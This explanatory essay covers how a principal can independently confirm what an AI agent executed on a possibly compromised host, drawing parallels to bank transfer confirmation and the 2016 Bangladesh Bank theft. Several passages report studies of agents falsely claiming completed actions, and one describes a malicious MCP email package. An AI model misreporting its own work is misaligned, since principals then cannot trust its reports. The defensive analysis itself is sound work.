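# Out-of-band confirmation of what an AI agent executed on a compromised host

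## Who writes the record of an agent's actions

Out-of-band confirmation means checking an action over a path separate from the system that carried it out. Banks use it to guard against infected customer computers by having the customer confirm each transfer over a second channel.

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as sending email, running commands, editing files or making purchases. The person or organisation it acts for, called the principal, usually learns what it did from the agent's own message and from a log on the machine where it ran. If an attacker controls that machine, both can be false and still look normal.

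### How an agent acts

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, defines an agent as "a model plus a harness". The model produces text. The harness is the program around it that passes messages, runs tools, applies permission rules and saves a transcript. Harnesses range from roughly 100 lines of code in Mini-SWE-Agent, one of the eleven, to about a million in the largest commercial products. The host is the machine and operating system on which the harness runs, often the principal's laptop or server.

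A model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, so it cannot send an email by itself. Suppose the principal types "send this report to our lawyer". The harness forwards the instruction to the model, along with a list of the available tools and the inputs each one accepts. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names the email tool and gives the lawyer's address and the file as arguments. The harness runs the tool with those arguments and includes the output (say, "message accepted") in its next request to the model. This repeats until the model returns ordinary text instead of another tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which describes OpenAI's coding agent Codex, notes that each turn ends with such a message, for instance a line telling the user that the agent has added the file they wanted. The harness usually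 logs the whole exchange as it goes.

The model has very little access to what happens between its request and the result. It receives a description of each tool and whatever output the harness returns, but never the tool's code. Codex resends the conversation history with every request, so the model's only information about its earlier actions is what the harness puts in that history. If the history is false, the model can summarize it accurately and still misreport what was executed.

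Where the tool runs also matters. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, but the customer's application executes most tool calls, typically including calls to an email tool.

### Five records of one email

The instruction to send the report can leave traces in at least five places.

| Record | Writer | What it can contain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's closing message | The model | A sentence such as "I sent the report to your lawyer" |
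| The harness log | The harness | The instruction, the tool call with its arguments, the result the tool returned |
| The operating system's record | The host's operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections made |
| The gateway log | A mail gateway on another machine | Sender, recipients, time, perhaps a fingerprint of the attachment |
| The recipient service's record | The law firm's mail service | Whether the message arrived, and its contents |

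The harness log is a self-written log because the same software carries out the actions and records them. An outside record covers the same actions but is written by a process or party that the host cannot alter. The gateway log and the law firm's record normally qualify. The operating system's record is harder to classify. A program other than the harness writes it, so it can expose a fault in the harness, but it sits on the same host, and an attacker with administrator powers can change it. Immediately forwarding each entry to another machine protects old entries but doesn't ensure that new ones are true.

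Real harness logs have little protection. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code stores transcripts as plain text in the user's home directory, protected only by the operating system's file permissions, and deletes them after 30 days by default. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) compared disk images from before and after each action to see what traces OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, leaves behind. The richest evidence was in the session transcripts, which contain the conversation, the model's reasoning and the tool calls. These transcripts are also stored in a folder on the host. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none in which an outsider could check the record without trusting the software that wrote it.

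A principal still has reason to read the harness log alongside the gateway's. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes logging built into the agent's runtime from logging collected at externally visible interfaces, and notes that built-in logging has direct access to agent-specific information. A mail gateway handles an email but has no record of the instruction that led to it, or of any other addresses the model considered first.

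### How the agent's own account goes wrong

An agent's closing message can be wrong even when the harness log is correct. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes ran three agents through twelve routine tasks. In some runs, an agent said it had finished an action without issuing the tool call for it. In a flight-booking run, the agent did click the Pay button, but it did not look at the resulting page. It wrote that a dialog had confirmed the payment, while the browser still showed the payment form. It then entered two flights in a calendar and told the user that the booking was complete.

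Agents' final reports often omit or misstate what they failed to do. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared each final report with the tool calls in the transcript. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, and in 80.4% of those runs the report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The measure was lenient, since reading a single line of a file counted as opening it.

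Part of the cause may be what the harness passes back to the agent. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents asserted a value they did not have, or made up a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases after a tool failed. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response flagged the failure; agents that received a clear error reported it. Clear errors may not prevent every false report, though. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark that puts agents under pressure, includes a Gmail cleanup in which the model exhausted its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

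An independent check seems to help a good deal. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports a false-success rate of 3% in settings where an independent process can verify the agent's actions, compared with 44–52% where only the agent acts. The settings also involve different task domains, which may explain some of the gap. If the harness works properly, a principal can catch a misreporting model by reading the harness log, without a separate channel.

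The harness can also introduce errors into the log. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. Dai and colleagues found that when the model sent several in one reply, the harness refused the reply and saved neither the reply nor the refusal. The log was therefore wrong about what the model had requested, though it could still be right about what the harness had executed, since the refused calls never ran. Even an accurate log can have too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an entry that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. The equivalent for the lawyer's email would be a line reading "email tool: success", with no address.

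A tool may also behave differently from its description. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload of a package called "postmark-mcp" to 15 September 2025. The package let agents send email through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. It used the name of Postmark, an email delivery company that was not involved. The early versions were harmless, but version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, contained one extra line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the attacker's server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists the same version as the first malicious one.

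With that package installed, the harness log for the lawyer's email would have shown the correct address, the correct file and a successful result. The law firm's copy would also have looked normal, because a blind copy is invisible to the other recipients. Only a record made by a sending-side service that handled the full list of recipients could show the extra recipient. Postmark told people who had used the package to remove it and check their email logs. The harness offers little protection against such a package. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts what a command can touch, covers only Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

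An attacker who controls the host can produce all of these errors at will. A host is compromised when an attacker, or faulty or malicious software, can change what runs on it and what its records contain. Tampering with the records need not take a sophisticated break-in. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) observes that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, whereas operating systems offer protections such as files that programs can add to but not edit. Those protections help against an ordinary program but fail against someone who administers the machine.

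On a compromised host, the attacker can let the model request an email to the lawyer, replace the address before the tool runs, return "message accepted" to the model, and log the lawyer's address. The model's closing message and the harness log then match each other and the principal's instruction, but both are wrong about where the report went. Sealing the log against later tampering does not prevent this. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes such a design, states that nothing guarantees the truth of entries written after a full compromise.

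### Request, execution and effect

"Did the agent send the report?" contains three questions, and the records answer them unequally.

The request is the tool call as the model issued it, with its arguments. The call may already contain an error, because the model has to turn "our lawyer" into an address, and the firm may have two lawyers. Gruber and Hilgert say an investigator's central question is how the agent's actions compare with what the user requested, knew or intended. A harness log is the best record of the request if it is accurate.

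Execution covers the program that actually ran, its arguments, and the message that left the machine. On a healthy host, the harness log records this too, up to the point where the tool's own code begins. On a compromised host, execution can differ from the request, as with the swapped address, and the gateway is better placed to record the difference.

The effect is the change in the world. The mail service may accept the report, but the law firm's filter may then reject it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a proposal for logging agent sessions, similarly says that a session log can contain every prompt, tool call and result without establishing the outcome. To confirm the effect, the principal needs the recipient's record or a reply from the lawyer.

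It is easy to read too much into a confirmation that establishes only one of these. "Delivered" on a phone screen could mean that the right report reached the right address, or that last year's draft went to an address with one wrong letter.

### Hashes, signatures and missing entries

A hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to find a different file that gives the same one. If the gateway computes the hash of the attachment it relayed, the principal can compare it with the hash of the report they meant to send to check that the files match.

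A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys, one private and one public. The owner of the private key computes the signature from a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly that message.

Engineers seal logs with a hash chain, signature or timestamp that shows whether a record changed after it was written. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so an edited entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. Someone who holds the whole chain can still hide the edit by recomputing the hashes from that point onward, which is why Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, ask that another party hold a checkpoint.

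A seal protects a record's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries. Completeness means that the record includes every action that took place. Zhao and colleagues take the idea of completeness from financial auditing, where an auditor tests separately whether recorded events happened and whether all events were recorded. If the harness sends a second email and never logs it, the log's signatures remain valid and its chain unbroken. They also remain intact if an entry was already false when it was sealed. To find the missing email, someone has to compare the log with a record from another writer.

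### A separate path and a separate writer

An out-of-band channel is a path to the principal that does not pass through the system under examination, such as a text message to the principal's phone. The harness might compose the message "Report sent to your lawyer" and hand it to a text-message service. Alternatively, the mail gateway might compose the message from the email it relayed, including the address and attachment it handled. Both texts reach the same phone over the same network, but if the host is compromised, the attacker can put anything in the harness's text.

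A separate path does not by itself provide independent evidence. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that any record using the word "verified" also name the validator, the source of the evidence and how far the validator is separate from the actor. A mail gateway's text would meet that standard for the recipient and the attachment, provided that all mail must pass through the gateway and nobody on the host can write to its log. It would not cover files the agent deleted or commands it ran the same afternoon.

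The principal's intended plan is the actions, with their arguments, that they wanted the agent to carry out. Can a separate channel confirm that the agent's executed actions matched that plan? What must be true of whoever writes the message sent over that channel?

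## Bank transfers confirmed on a second device

Banks had to answer both questions for one kind of action, the credit transfer. Here the compromised host is the customer's computer. The same bank that carries out the transfer writes the message that the customer reads on a second device before the money leaves.

### Malware in the browser

A man-in-the-browser attack uses malware inside the customer's browser. When the customer enters a transfer, the malware changes it before it leaves the computer, but the page still shows what the customer typed. Augusto Paes de Barros demonstrated the threat in a 2005 talk, and Philipp Gühring named it in 2007. Trojan families such as Zeus and SpyEye were soon using it against ordinary customers. Some malware also edits the account overview, so the browser lists the intended payee even after the bank has paid somebody else.

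The malware changes the transfer before the browser encrypts it, so encryption between browser and bank doesn't help. A stronger login doesn't help either, because the malware waits for the real customer to log in. Trubini and Simsek (2026), in *Authentisierung und Autorisierung im Digital Banking*, an overview from the Swiss security firm cnlab, conclude that two-factor login does not protect against malware on a device. The only remedy they see is for the customer to check and confirm the transaction on a second device. The EU's cybersecurity agency had advised banks in 2012 to assume that every customer's PC was infected.

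### Paper lists, text messages and card readers

German banks ask for a one-time code, called a transaction number (TAN), with each transfer. Customers have obtained these codes in several ways, and the method determines whether an altered transfer gets through.

The oldest source of confirmation numbers is a printed list of perhaps fifty that the bank sends by post. In a later version, called iTAN, the bank asks for a particular entry, say the seventeenth. Haupert (2019) points out in *Sicherheit mobiler Bankgeschäfte zwischen Innovation und Regulierung*, a dissertation on the security of German online banking, that the numbers are fixed when the bank prints the list, so none of them can depend on a particular transfer. The customer also sees the transfer only in the browser.

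A separate device can have the same weakness. Some banks issue tokens that display a new code at short intervals, but these tokens have no information about the transfer. Trubini and Simsek note that tokens, like paper lists, provide no second channel for the transaction.

When a bank sends a confirmation code by text message (SMS), it writes the text from the order it has received. The text gives the payee's account number, the amount and a code that is valid only for that order, so a customer whose computer is infected can see on the phone where the money would really go. The weak points are the phone and the network. According to Haupert, phone networks encrypt a text at most as far as the base station, and because the text contains the code, anyone who can read it can approve the transfer. Criminals have ordered replacement SIM cards in victims' names. In 2017, thieves in Germany intercepted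 bank texts through a weakness in the signalling system that connects phone networks. Others infected both the computer and the phone, as in the Eurograbber thefts of 2012, which took about €36 million.

chipTAN uses a small card reader with its own screen. The customer inserts a bank card whose chip holds a secret key that nobody can practically copy. The bank can check codes made with that key. A transfer then runs as follows:

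1. The customer enters the transfer in the browser, which sends it to the bank.
2. The bank holds the order and creates a start code, a value used for this order only. It sends the start code, the payee's account number and the amount back to the browser as a flickering barcode.
3. The customer holds the reader against the computer screen, and light sensors in the reader pick up the data.
4. The reader shows the account number and the amount. The customer compares them with the invoice and presses a button to confirm.
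5. The card computes a code from the start code, the account number and the amount. The customer types it into the browser.
6. The bank checks the code against the order it is holding and pays only if the two match.

The code is T = f(K, s, p, a), where K is the secret key, s the start code, p the payee's account number and a the amount. Malware on the computer can read s, p, a and eventually T, but without K it cannot compute the code for a different payee.

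Customers can also type the start code, account number and amount into the reader by hand, which does away with the barcode.

### A transfer of €480

Suppose a customer owes a plumber €480.00, payable to account 5320130007. The malware changes the account to the thief's, 8841092615, and leaves the amount alone. (Both account numbers are invented, and real European ones are longer.) Haupert uses the same pattern in his scenarios, because people generally know how much they owe but don't know the payee's account number.

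The browser shows 5320130007. The bank receives an order to pay €480.00 to 8841092615.

If the customer confirms transfers with codes from a paper list, the bank asks for code seventeen, the customer types it, and the bank pays the thief. The customer may not find out until the plumber sends a payment reminder.

If the bank confirms transfers by text message, the phone shows the amount, €480.00, and the recipient's account number, 8841092615, along with a confirmation code. A customer who reads only the code and enters it loses the money, whereas comparing the other details with the invoice would reveal the mismatch in time to stop the transfer.

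With chipTAN, if the malware passes on the bank's barcode unchanged, the reader shows the thief's account, 8841092615, and the customer can catch the alteration in step 4. If the malware replaces the barcode so that the reader shows the plumber's account, 5320130007, the customer sees nothing wrong and confirms. But the card then computes f(K, s, 5320130007, 480.00), while the bank expects f(K, s, 8841092615, 480.00). The codes differ, so the bank rejects the transfer in step 6.

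Typing the data by hand can remove the need to compare anything. If the customer copies 5320130007 into the reader from a paper invoice, the bank again rejects the code, but this works only if the number comes from the invoice. Trubini and Simsek describe a card reader into which customers type the digits of the account number that the browser specifies. They don't count it as an independent second channel.

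| Source of the code | What the customer sees outside the browser | Where the altered transfer can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Paper list | Nothing about the transfer | Nowhere before payment |
| Text message | Account number and amount, as the bank received them | At the phone, if the customer compares |
| chipTAN | Account number and amount, on the reader | At the reader, if the customer compares; at the bank, if malware changed the data sent to the reader |

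In every row, the customer wants to make a payment. Criminals have also used pretexts, such as a "test transfer" that the bank supposedly requires. The reader then shows the thief's account correctly, and the customer approves the transfer anyway.

### What EU law requires of the code

The EU's second payment services directive, PSD2, requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. This means at least two elements out of something the customer knows, something they possess and something they are, such as a fingerprint. Technical standards that took effect in September 2019 add dynamic linking, the rule that a payment approval code is valid only for one amount and one payee. Article 5 of the standards, *Dynamic linking*, has four requirements:

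- (a) The payer is aware of the amount and the payee.
- (b) The code is specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to when starting the payment.
- (c) The code that the provider accepts corresponds to that original amount and payee.
- (d) Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

Providers must also protect the confidentiality, authenticity and integrity of the amount, the payee and whatever they display to the payer, in every phase of the process.

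A bank can enforce (c) and (d) automatically, but only against the order it received, because it does not directly know which payee the customer intended. In the €480 example, a code for 8841092615 is specific to one amount and one payee, matches the order at the bank, and would stop working if anything changed. The code is computed correctly, but the transfer is still wrong. Haupert likewise says that the bank can assure customers that the data on their device are the data it received, but that customers have to judge whether those are the data they wanted.

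Much therefore depends on the display. For a transfer, it needs to show only an account number and an amount. In the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, by contrast, the signers could not read the transactions on their devices.

Haupert turned the standards into five criteria: nobody can copy the device or card, each code is specific to one order, the code is protected, the bank controls the path over which the payment data travel, and the customer has a secure display. chipTAN met all five. Paper lists could be copied, their codes were not specific to one order, and they had no secure display. From September 2019, banks could no longer use them for such payments.

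Text messages were more contentious. Haupert judged that they were not adequately protected in transit and could not guarantee a secure display, since many customers receive the text on the same phone they bank with. The German Banking Industry Committee told a consumer organisation in late 2018 that text codes complied, stressing that they were a valid possession element. Haupert agrees that a SIM card counts as something the customer possesses, but says this does not establish that the text is confidential or unaltered. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafted the standards, also accepted the possession element and pointed to the separate duty to protect the code.

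### One code for many payments

Companies often approve payments in batches, such as a month's salaries. Article 5 requires the code for a batch to be specific to the total amount and the specified payees. Somebody asked the EBA whether the payer must then be made aware of every payee, and noted that this would be impractical for a long list.

Under the EBA's reply, *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, the provider must link the code to every payee in the batch, but the payer need only be able to check the list "should the payer wish to do so".

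In a batch of 300 salaries totalling €840,000, malware could replace one employee's account with a thief's before the batch reaches the bank. The total would stay the same, and the code would cover the thief's account along with the other 299. Linking the code to every payee stops a swap made after approval. To find an earlier swap, someone has to open the list on a device the malware does not control and compare it with the payroll, which the law does not require the payer to do.

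The security firm RedTeam Pentesting reported in 2009 that chipTAN readers displayed only the number of payments and their total for a batch. Some banks responded by treating a batch with a single entry as an ordinary transfer, so that the reader would show the payee. For longer batches, the reader still did not show the payees. A principal who approves a list of an agent's purchases all at once faces much the same choice between reading every entry and trusting the total.

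### The new payment rules of 2026

By early December 2026, the EU was close to adopting a Payment Services Regulation and a third directive, PSD3, but they had not yet replaced these rules. Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) dates the publication of the final agreed texts to 23 April and lists enhanced authentication rules among the changes. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none. Shortly afterwards, Berryman (2026) wrote in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that "nothing is law yet". A European Parliament committee approved the payment rules on 1 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), with the final vote due on 14 December.

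Even after a positive vote, Article 5 will probably continue to apply well into 2028. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, a news agency report on the Council's decision, says the regulation's measures will start to apply in stages between 18 and 21 months after publication. PwC Legal, working from the compromise texts, gives 21 months after entry into force, and 27 for some provisions. Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* notes that the EBA will issue new technical standards under the regulation, so the detailed rules on codes could still change.

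The package also extends name checks, which compare the payee's name with the account number, to every credit transfer. In the €480 example, this check could expose the thief, whose account is unlikely to be in the plumber's name. It would help much less if the warning appeared only in the infected browser, where malware could remove it.

### Whether customers compare

The second device gives customers a chance to notice a wrong account number. Several studies have measured how often they take it.

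At Queensland University of Technology, Mohammed AlZomai built a simulated online bank, asked participants to make transfers using codes sent by text, and then altered the account number. *Human error puts online banking security at risk* (2007), the university's announcement, reports that 21% of the obvious alterations, where five or more digits differed, succeeded. When only one digit differed, 61% succeeded.

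The 21% figure is more useful because a thief exploiting a one-digit change would need an account whose number differs from the intended payee's in a single place, and such a change would fail the check digits in today's international account numbers (IBANs) unless another digit changed too. The participants were playing a role, and people may look more carefully when their own savings are at stake. Still, about one in five missed a plainly visible difference even though the channel worked perfectly. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) concludes that confirming each transaction out of band stops certain attacks but remains vulnerable to other obvious ones.

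A decade later the results were similar. *Betrugsschutz beim Online-Banking* (Rötting, Schmuntzsch and Paulisch, 2017) reports that 28% of participants in a Berlin user study used the code without checking the amount or the account number. The chipTAN reader may have distracted some of them. Slides on the study from TU Berlin (2017) show that participants rated text codes as significantly more usable than chipTAN, which the researchers attributed to the many failed attempts to get the barcode into the reader. They said these attempts took up all of people's attention, and once the reader worked, people had "tunnel vision" and quickly finished the transfer. ChipTAN could therefore make users less likely to check the transfer details, even though it offers better technical protection.

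Haupert and Gabert (2019), in *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, tested what customers compare the transfer details on the second device with. They asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices by credit transfer. Each participant started the transfers on a PC and confirmed them with the method they used at their own bank, which was a text message, a chipTAN reader or an app on a separate device. The first transfer went through normally. In the second, the researchers secretly replaced the payee's account number and left the amount unchanged.

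They also displayed the false account number on the confirmation page, where the customer enters the code. A participant who compared the device with that page therefore found that everything matched, and only the invoice still had the right number.

The researchers called the attack "highly effective". Many participants checked against the page instead of the invoice, and most did not verify their transfers at all. People with a technical background, or with experience of several confirmation methods, were less likely to fall for it. All participants had a working second device that received the bank's data unaltered.

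Haupert argues that banks train people to make the wrong comparison by repeating the transfer details in the browser. He found that Commerzbank, Comdirect and Germany's cooperative banks all repeated them on the confirmation page. In April 2019 the savings bank in Nuremberg left them out for chipTAN users but showed them to customers who used its app or text messages. Its terms required customers to compare the data on the device with the data they intended for the transaction. Phones can make the problem worse. When Apple's software offers to insert a code from a text message automatically, the suggestion shows the amount but not the payee.

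Checking a transfer against the invoice also doesn't protect the customer if the invoice is false. Many invoices arrive by email, so malware on the computer, or a thief with access to the mailbox, can change the account number before the customer reads it. A customer who follows every rule can then still pay the thief. Saved payees cause a related problem because the browser fills in the account number, and the customer may have no document at hand to check it against. Haupert suggests that shops could post a paper invoice with the goods, and that banks could hide part of a saved account number so that the customer has to supply it from another source. Both measures give the customer a copy of the intended payment details that the infected computer has not handled.

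### The transfer and its confirmation on one phone

Smartphones let banks replace the card reader with an app. In a survey that Norisbank commissioned in late 2016, 36% of respondents used text codes, 31% chip readers, 25% paper lists and only 8% apps. By April 2018, 17% of the German savings banks' roughly 50 million customers used apps. *An easy target for hackers* (2015), a press release from the University of Erlangen–Nuremberg, names Hypovereinsbank and DKB among the other banks that were introducing app codes.

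*On App-based Matrix Code Authentication in Online Banking* (Haupert and Müller, 2018) distinguishes apps by where the customer starts the transfer. With two-device authentication, the customer starts it on a computer and confirms it in an app on the phone. With two-app authentication, a banking app and a confirmation app run on the same phone. One-app authentication puts both steps in a single app.

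The same confirmation app can work in more than one of these arrangements. With photoTAN, for instance, the customer photographs a coloured pattern on the computer screen and the app displays the payee and amount. If the customer banks on the phone, the banking app passes the data straight to the photoTAN app. FAU's *PhotoTAN banking on mobile devices is not secure* (2016) quotes Haupert as saying the procedure is "safe in principle as it involves two separate devices". If both apps run on one phone, malware that controls the operating system can control what both of them display.

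The researchers first demonstrated this in 2015 with pushTAN, the savings banks' method. Haupert and Müller's *AppTAN (In)Security* shows a customer entering a transfer of €0.10 to the tax office. Both the banking app and the pushTAN app displayed that transfer, and the customer confirmed it. The bank instead sent €13.37 to Haupert. The change was visible only in the details of the account statement.

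The savings banks' association replied that the attack worked only under laboratory conditions. The objection had some merit, because the researchers had heavily prepared the phone. For their next demonstration, in 2016, they used a phone that its owner had not modified, but they still assumed that malware could take full control of it through a weakness in Android.

This time the researchers altered transfers at Deutsche Bank, Commerzbank and Norisbank. They controlled the order that reached the bank and the details shown in both the banking app and the photoTAN app. The customer saw the intended payee and amount at every step, while the bank received a valid code for a different transfer. Dynamic linking worked as designed, since the code belonged to the order the bank executed. The customer could have noticed the change only by checking the account from another device. Comdirect, a fourth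 bank, avoided this attack because it supported photoTAN only with two devices. However, the researchers were able to copy the photoTAN apps of all four banks to a second phone, where the copies generated the same codes.

When reporters asked about the findings, the banks said they knew of no claims to date. On a web page for customers, Haupert and Müller agreed that no damage had become public, and suggested that this was partly because few people yet used such apps. A 2016 survey supports that explanation, since only 13% of German online banking users started and confirmed transfers on the same device.

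The fullest reply came from the vendor OneSpan, whose protection software the researchers had circumvented in one of the apps. In *Mitigating Transaction Manipulation Attacks against App-based Authentication Schemes* (2016), OneSpan rated the probability of such an attack as low. It argued that malware this advanced existed only in research labs, that taking over many different phone models was hard, and that transfer limits in banking apps kept the possible gain small. It promised to patch the weakness in its software.

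The argument about scale was open to challenge even then. Haupert and Müller cite an estimate that a single malware family, HummingBad, had already taken over more than ten million devices. Its operators used the devices to show advertisements, so the estimate is evidence that criminals could take control of phones in large numbers, but little evidence of how often they would attack bank transfers. OneSpan agreed with the researchers on the structural point and recommended a separate hardware device to mitigate the attack completely.

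Regulators were more permissive. An early EBA paper had suggested that the channels for starting and confirming a payment should be independent or segregated. The final draft of February 2017 dropped this and asked only for "separated secure execution environments" on a phone. The EBA also stated that one phone could serve for both steps. Haupert considered this too weak. He noted in 2019 that only certain Android phones had hardware that could display and confirm a payment separately from the rest of the system, and that Apple offered nothing comparable. He worried more about using a single app than two, because one serious flaw in it could be enough to compromise both steps.

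Trubini and Simsek still make the same distinction in 2026. They rate a computer combined with an independent phone as highly secure against malware, even though malware is common on PCs. They give banking on a single phone a middling rating, because phones have less malware but an infected one leaves no independent second factor. They also warn that when a bank offers several methods, as many do, the weakest one sets the level of protection for every customer who cannot switch it off, including those who confirm their own transfers with a card reader.

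## Bangladesh Bank, 2016: confirmations printed by the hacked machine

In February 2016, hackers used the systems of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, to order payments of $951 million from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York Fed paid out $101 million. A bank in Sri Lanka returned $20 million of that, and the other $81 million disappeared in the Philippines. Bangladesh Bank routinely printed confirmations of its payments, but the printer got its text from the machine the hackers controlled.

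*North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, which the US Department of Justice issued in 2018, attributes the theft to a hacking team sponsored by the North Korean government.

### How a bank sends a payment through Swift

Swift, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is a cooperative that carries payment instructions between more than 11,000 banks and other institutions. The banks themselves move the money. To pay from its dollar account, Bangladesh Bank wrote an order in Alliance Access, a program on its server in Dhaka. The program sent the order over Swift's network to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The Fed checked the format and the authentication, debited the account and passed the money to another US bank, which forwarded it to the payee's bank. The Fed sent debit confirmations and balance statements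 back to Dhaka over the same network.

According to the US Department of Justice's 2018 criminal complaint, Alliance Access entered the details of incoming messages in a database and formatted the messages for a file or a printer. Bangladesh Bank's printer was in a secure room on the tenth floor. *The Lazarus heist*, White and Lee's BBC account of the theft, describes the printouts as a paper back-up record of all transfers.

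The same server supplied the text for the printed sheets and the entries in the database, so both were copies of the server's own log. Nobody can edit a printed sheet over a network, but that did not make the printouts independent of the server.

### What the malware changed

The hackers got into the bank's network in early 2015 through emails from an invented job seeker. They reached the Swift server on 29 January 2016. They had an operator's login details, so the orders they wrote carried valid authentication.

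BAE Systems' *Two bytes to $951m* (2016) analyses malware that the company linked to the theft. The malware could delete messages about chosen transactions from the local database and change the amounts in messages that reported balances. It could also intercept incoming confirmations and send altered copies to the printer. An official who checked the printouts against the database would then have found no mismatch.

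BAE found the malware in an online collection and had not examined the bank's servers. Reuters' *These Cyber Thieves Hacked the Heart of the Global Financial System* (2016) reported that Bangladeshi investigators had not found it at that time either. The US Department of Justice later confirmed that the hackers used this program to delete the messages that ordered the fraudulent payments. The hackers had set it to erase itself at 06:00 on 6 February, but bank staff had shut the server down the day before, and the erasure failed when they restarted it.

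It is less clear whether the printer ever produced an altered confirmation. Staff found an empty tray, and Bangladesh Bank later said the malware had disabled the printer. Insurance Journal (2016), drawing on the bank's complaint to the police, quotes the duty official, Zubair Bin Huda: "We thought it was a common problem just like any other day." He asked colleagues to fix the printer and went home. The empty tray at least gave somebody a reason to look at the system, which well-forged confirmations would not have done.

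### Five days in February

The hackers took advantage of banks closing on different days in three countries. The weekend in Bangladesh is Friday and Saturday, New York's is Saturday and Sunday, and banks in the Philippines were closed on Monday 8 February for the Lunar New Year. The times below come mainly from a 2016 Reuters investigation by Das and Spicer, The Daily Star's *BB fund*, and Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), which opened its lawsuit against the Philippine bank that received the money.

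| Dhaka | Elsewhere | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Thu 4 Feb, 20:36 | New York, Thu 09:36 | The hackers log in to the Swift system |
| Thu 4 Feb, from 20:55 | New York, Thu from 09:55 | Orders reach the Fed, which rejects nearly all of them because they do not name an intermediary bank |
| Fri 5 Feb, by 00:02 | New York, Thu 13:02 | The hackers have begun resending the orders with the missing details, and the Fed has sent four payments worth $81 million |
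| Fri 5 Feb, 04:55 | New York, Thu 17:55 | The Fed sends Bangladesh Bank a query about 12 orders |
| Fri 5 Feb, morning | | Huda finds the printer tray empty |
| Fri 5 Feb, 13:13 | Manila, Fri 15:13 | $22.7 million leaves one of the thieves' accounts |
| Sat 6 Feb, from 03:09 | New York, Fri from 16:09 | The Fed asks about four orders it has paid and 30 it has not |
| Sat 6 Feb, 12:30 | New York, Sat 01:30 | Staff print the messages manually and see the Fed's questions |
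| Sat 6 Feb, 13:31 | New York, Sat 02:31 | Bangladesh Bank emails its first request to stop payment |
| Mon 8 Feb, about noon | New York, Mon 01:00 | Bangladesh Bank sends a recall request through Swift, which is working again |
| Tue 9 Feb, morning | New York, Mon evening | The Fed reports that it has alerted the intermediary banks |
| Tue 9 Feb | Manila, Tue | Nearly all the remaining money leaves the accounts |

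Most reports give the number of orders as 35, but The Daily Star reports 70, worth $1.94 billion. The 70 probably include both rounds, since Bangladesh Bank's complaint describes 36 orders in the first and 34 in the second.

When the Philippine bank finally froze the accounts, they held $68,305. The Philippine government later recovered about $15 million from a casino owner and returned it to Bangladesh, but $66.4 million is still missing, according to a Bengali-language article by the news site bdnews24 (2026). The article also reports that on 25 November 2026 the Bangladeshi police missed the deadline for their investigation report for the hundredth time. The court set a new deadline of 30 December.

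### Outside records and the path back to Dhaka

Several parties outside Dhaka had records that the hackers could not alter. Swift had the messages, the Fed had the orders and debits, three US banks had the onward transfers, and the receiving banks in Manila and Sri Lanka had the credits. When Huda's team finally read the Fed's questions, they searched their system for the matching debit confirmations and found none. This mismatch with the Fed's records made them suspect something worse than a broken printer.

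The outside records were accurate, but none showed that the orders were fraudulent. The orders had come from Bangladesh Bank's own server with valid authentication, and the Fed had no list of the payments that officials in Dhaka intended to make. Retail banks have the same difficulty when malware in a customer's browser changes the payee.

Luck helped stop most of the money. The thieves' accounts were at a branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. The name led the Fed to examine the orders more closely. A person familiar with the Fed's handling of the case told Das and Spicer it was a "total fluke" that the Fed did not pay the full $951 million. The Sri Lankan bank became suspicious because $20 million was an unusually large sum and the order misspelled "Foundation" as "Fundation".

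The Fed's queries show that a message written on a safe computer can still go unread if it is sent to a hacked one. The Fed wrote its first query within hours of the theft, on computers the hackers did not control, but sent it over Swift to the hacked server. Nobody in Dhaka read it for more than 30 hours, and the Fed did not try another route. When Bangladesh Bank's staff wanted to reply, they had to look for contact details on the Fed's website, where they found an email address, a fax number and telephone numbers that the Fed monitored only on working days.

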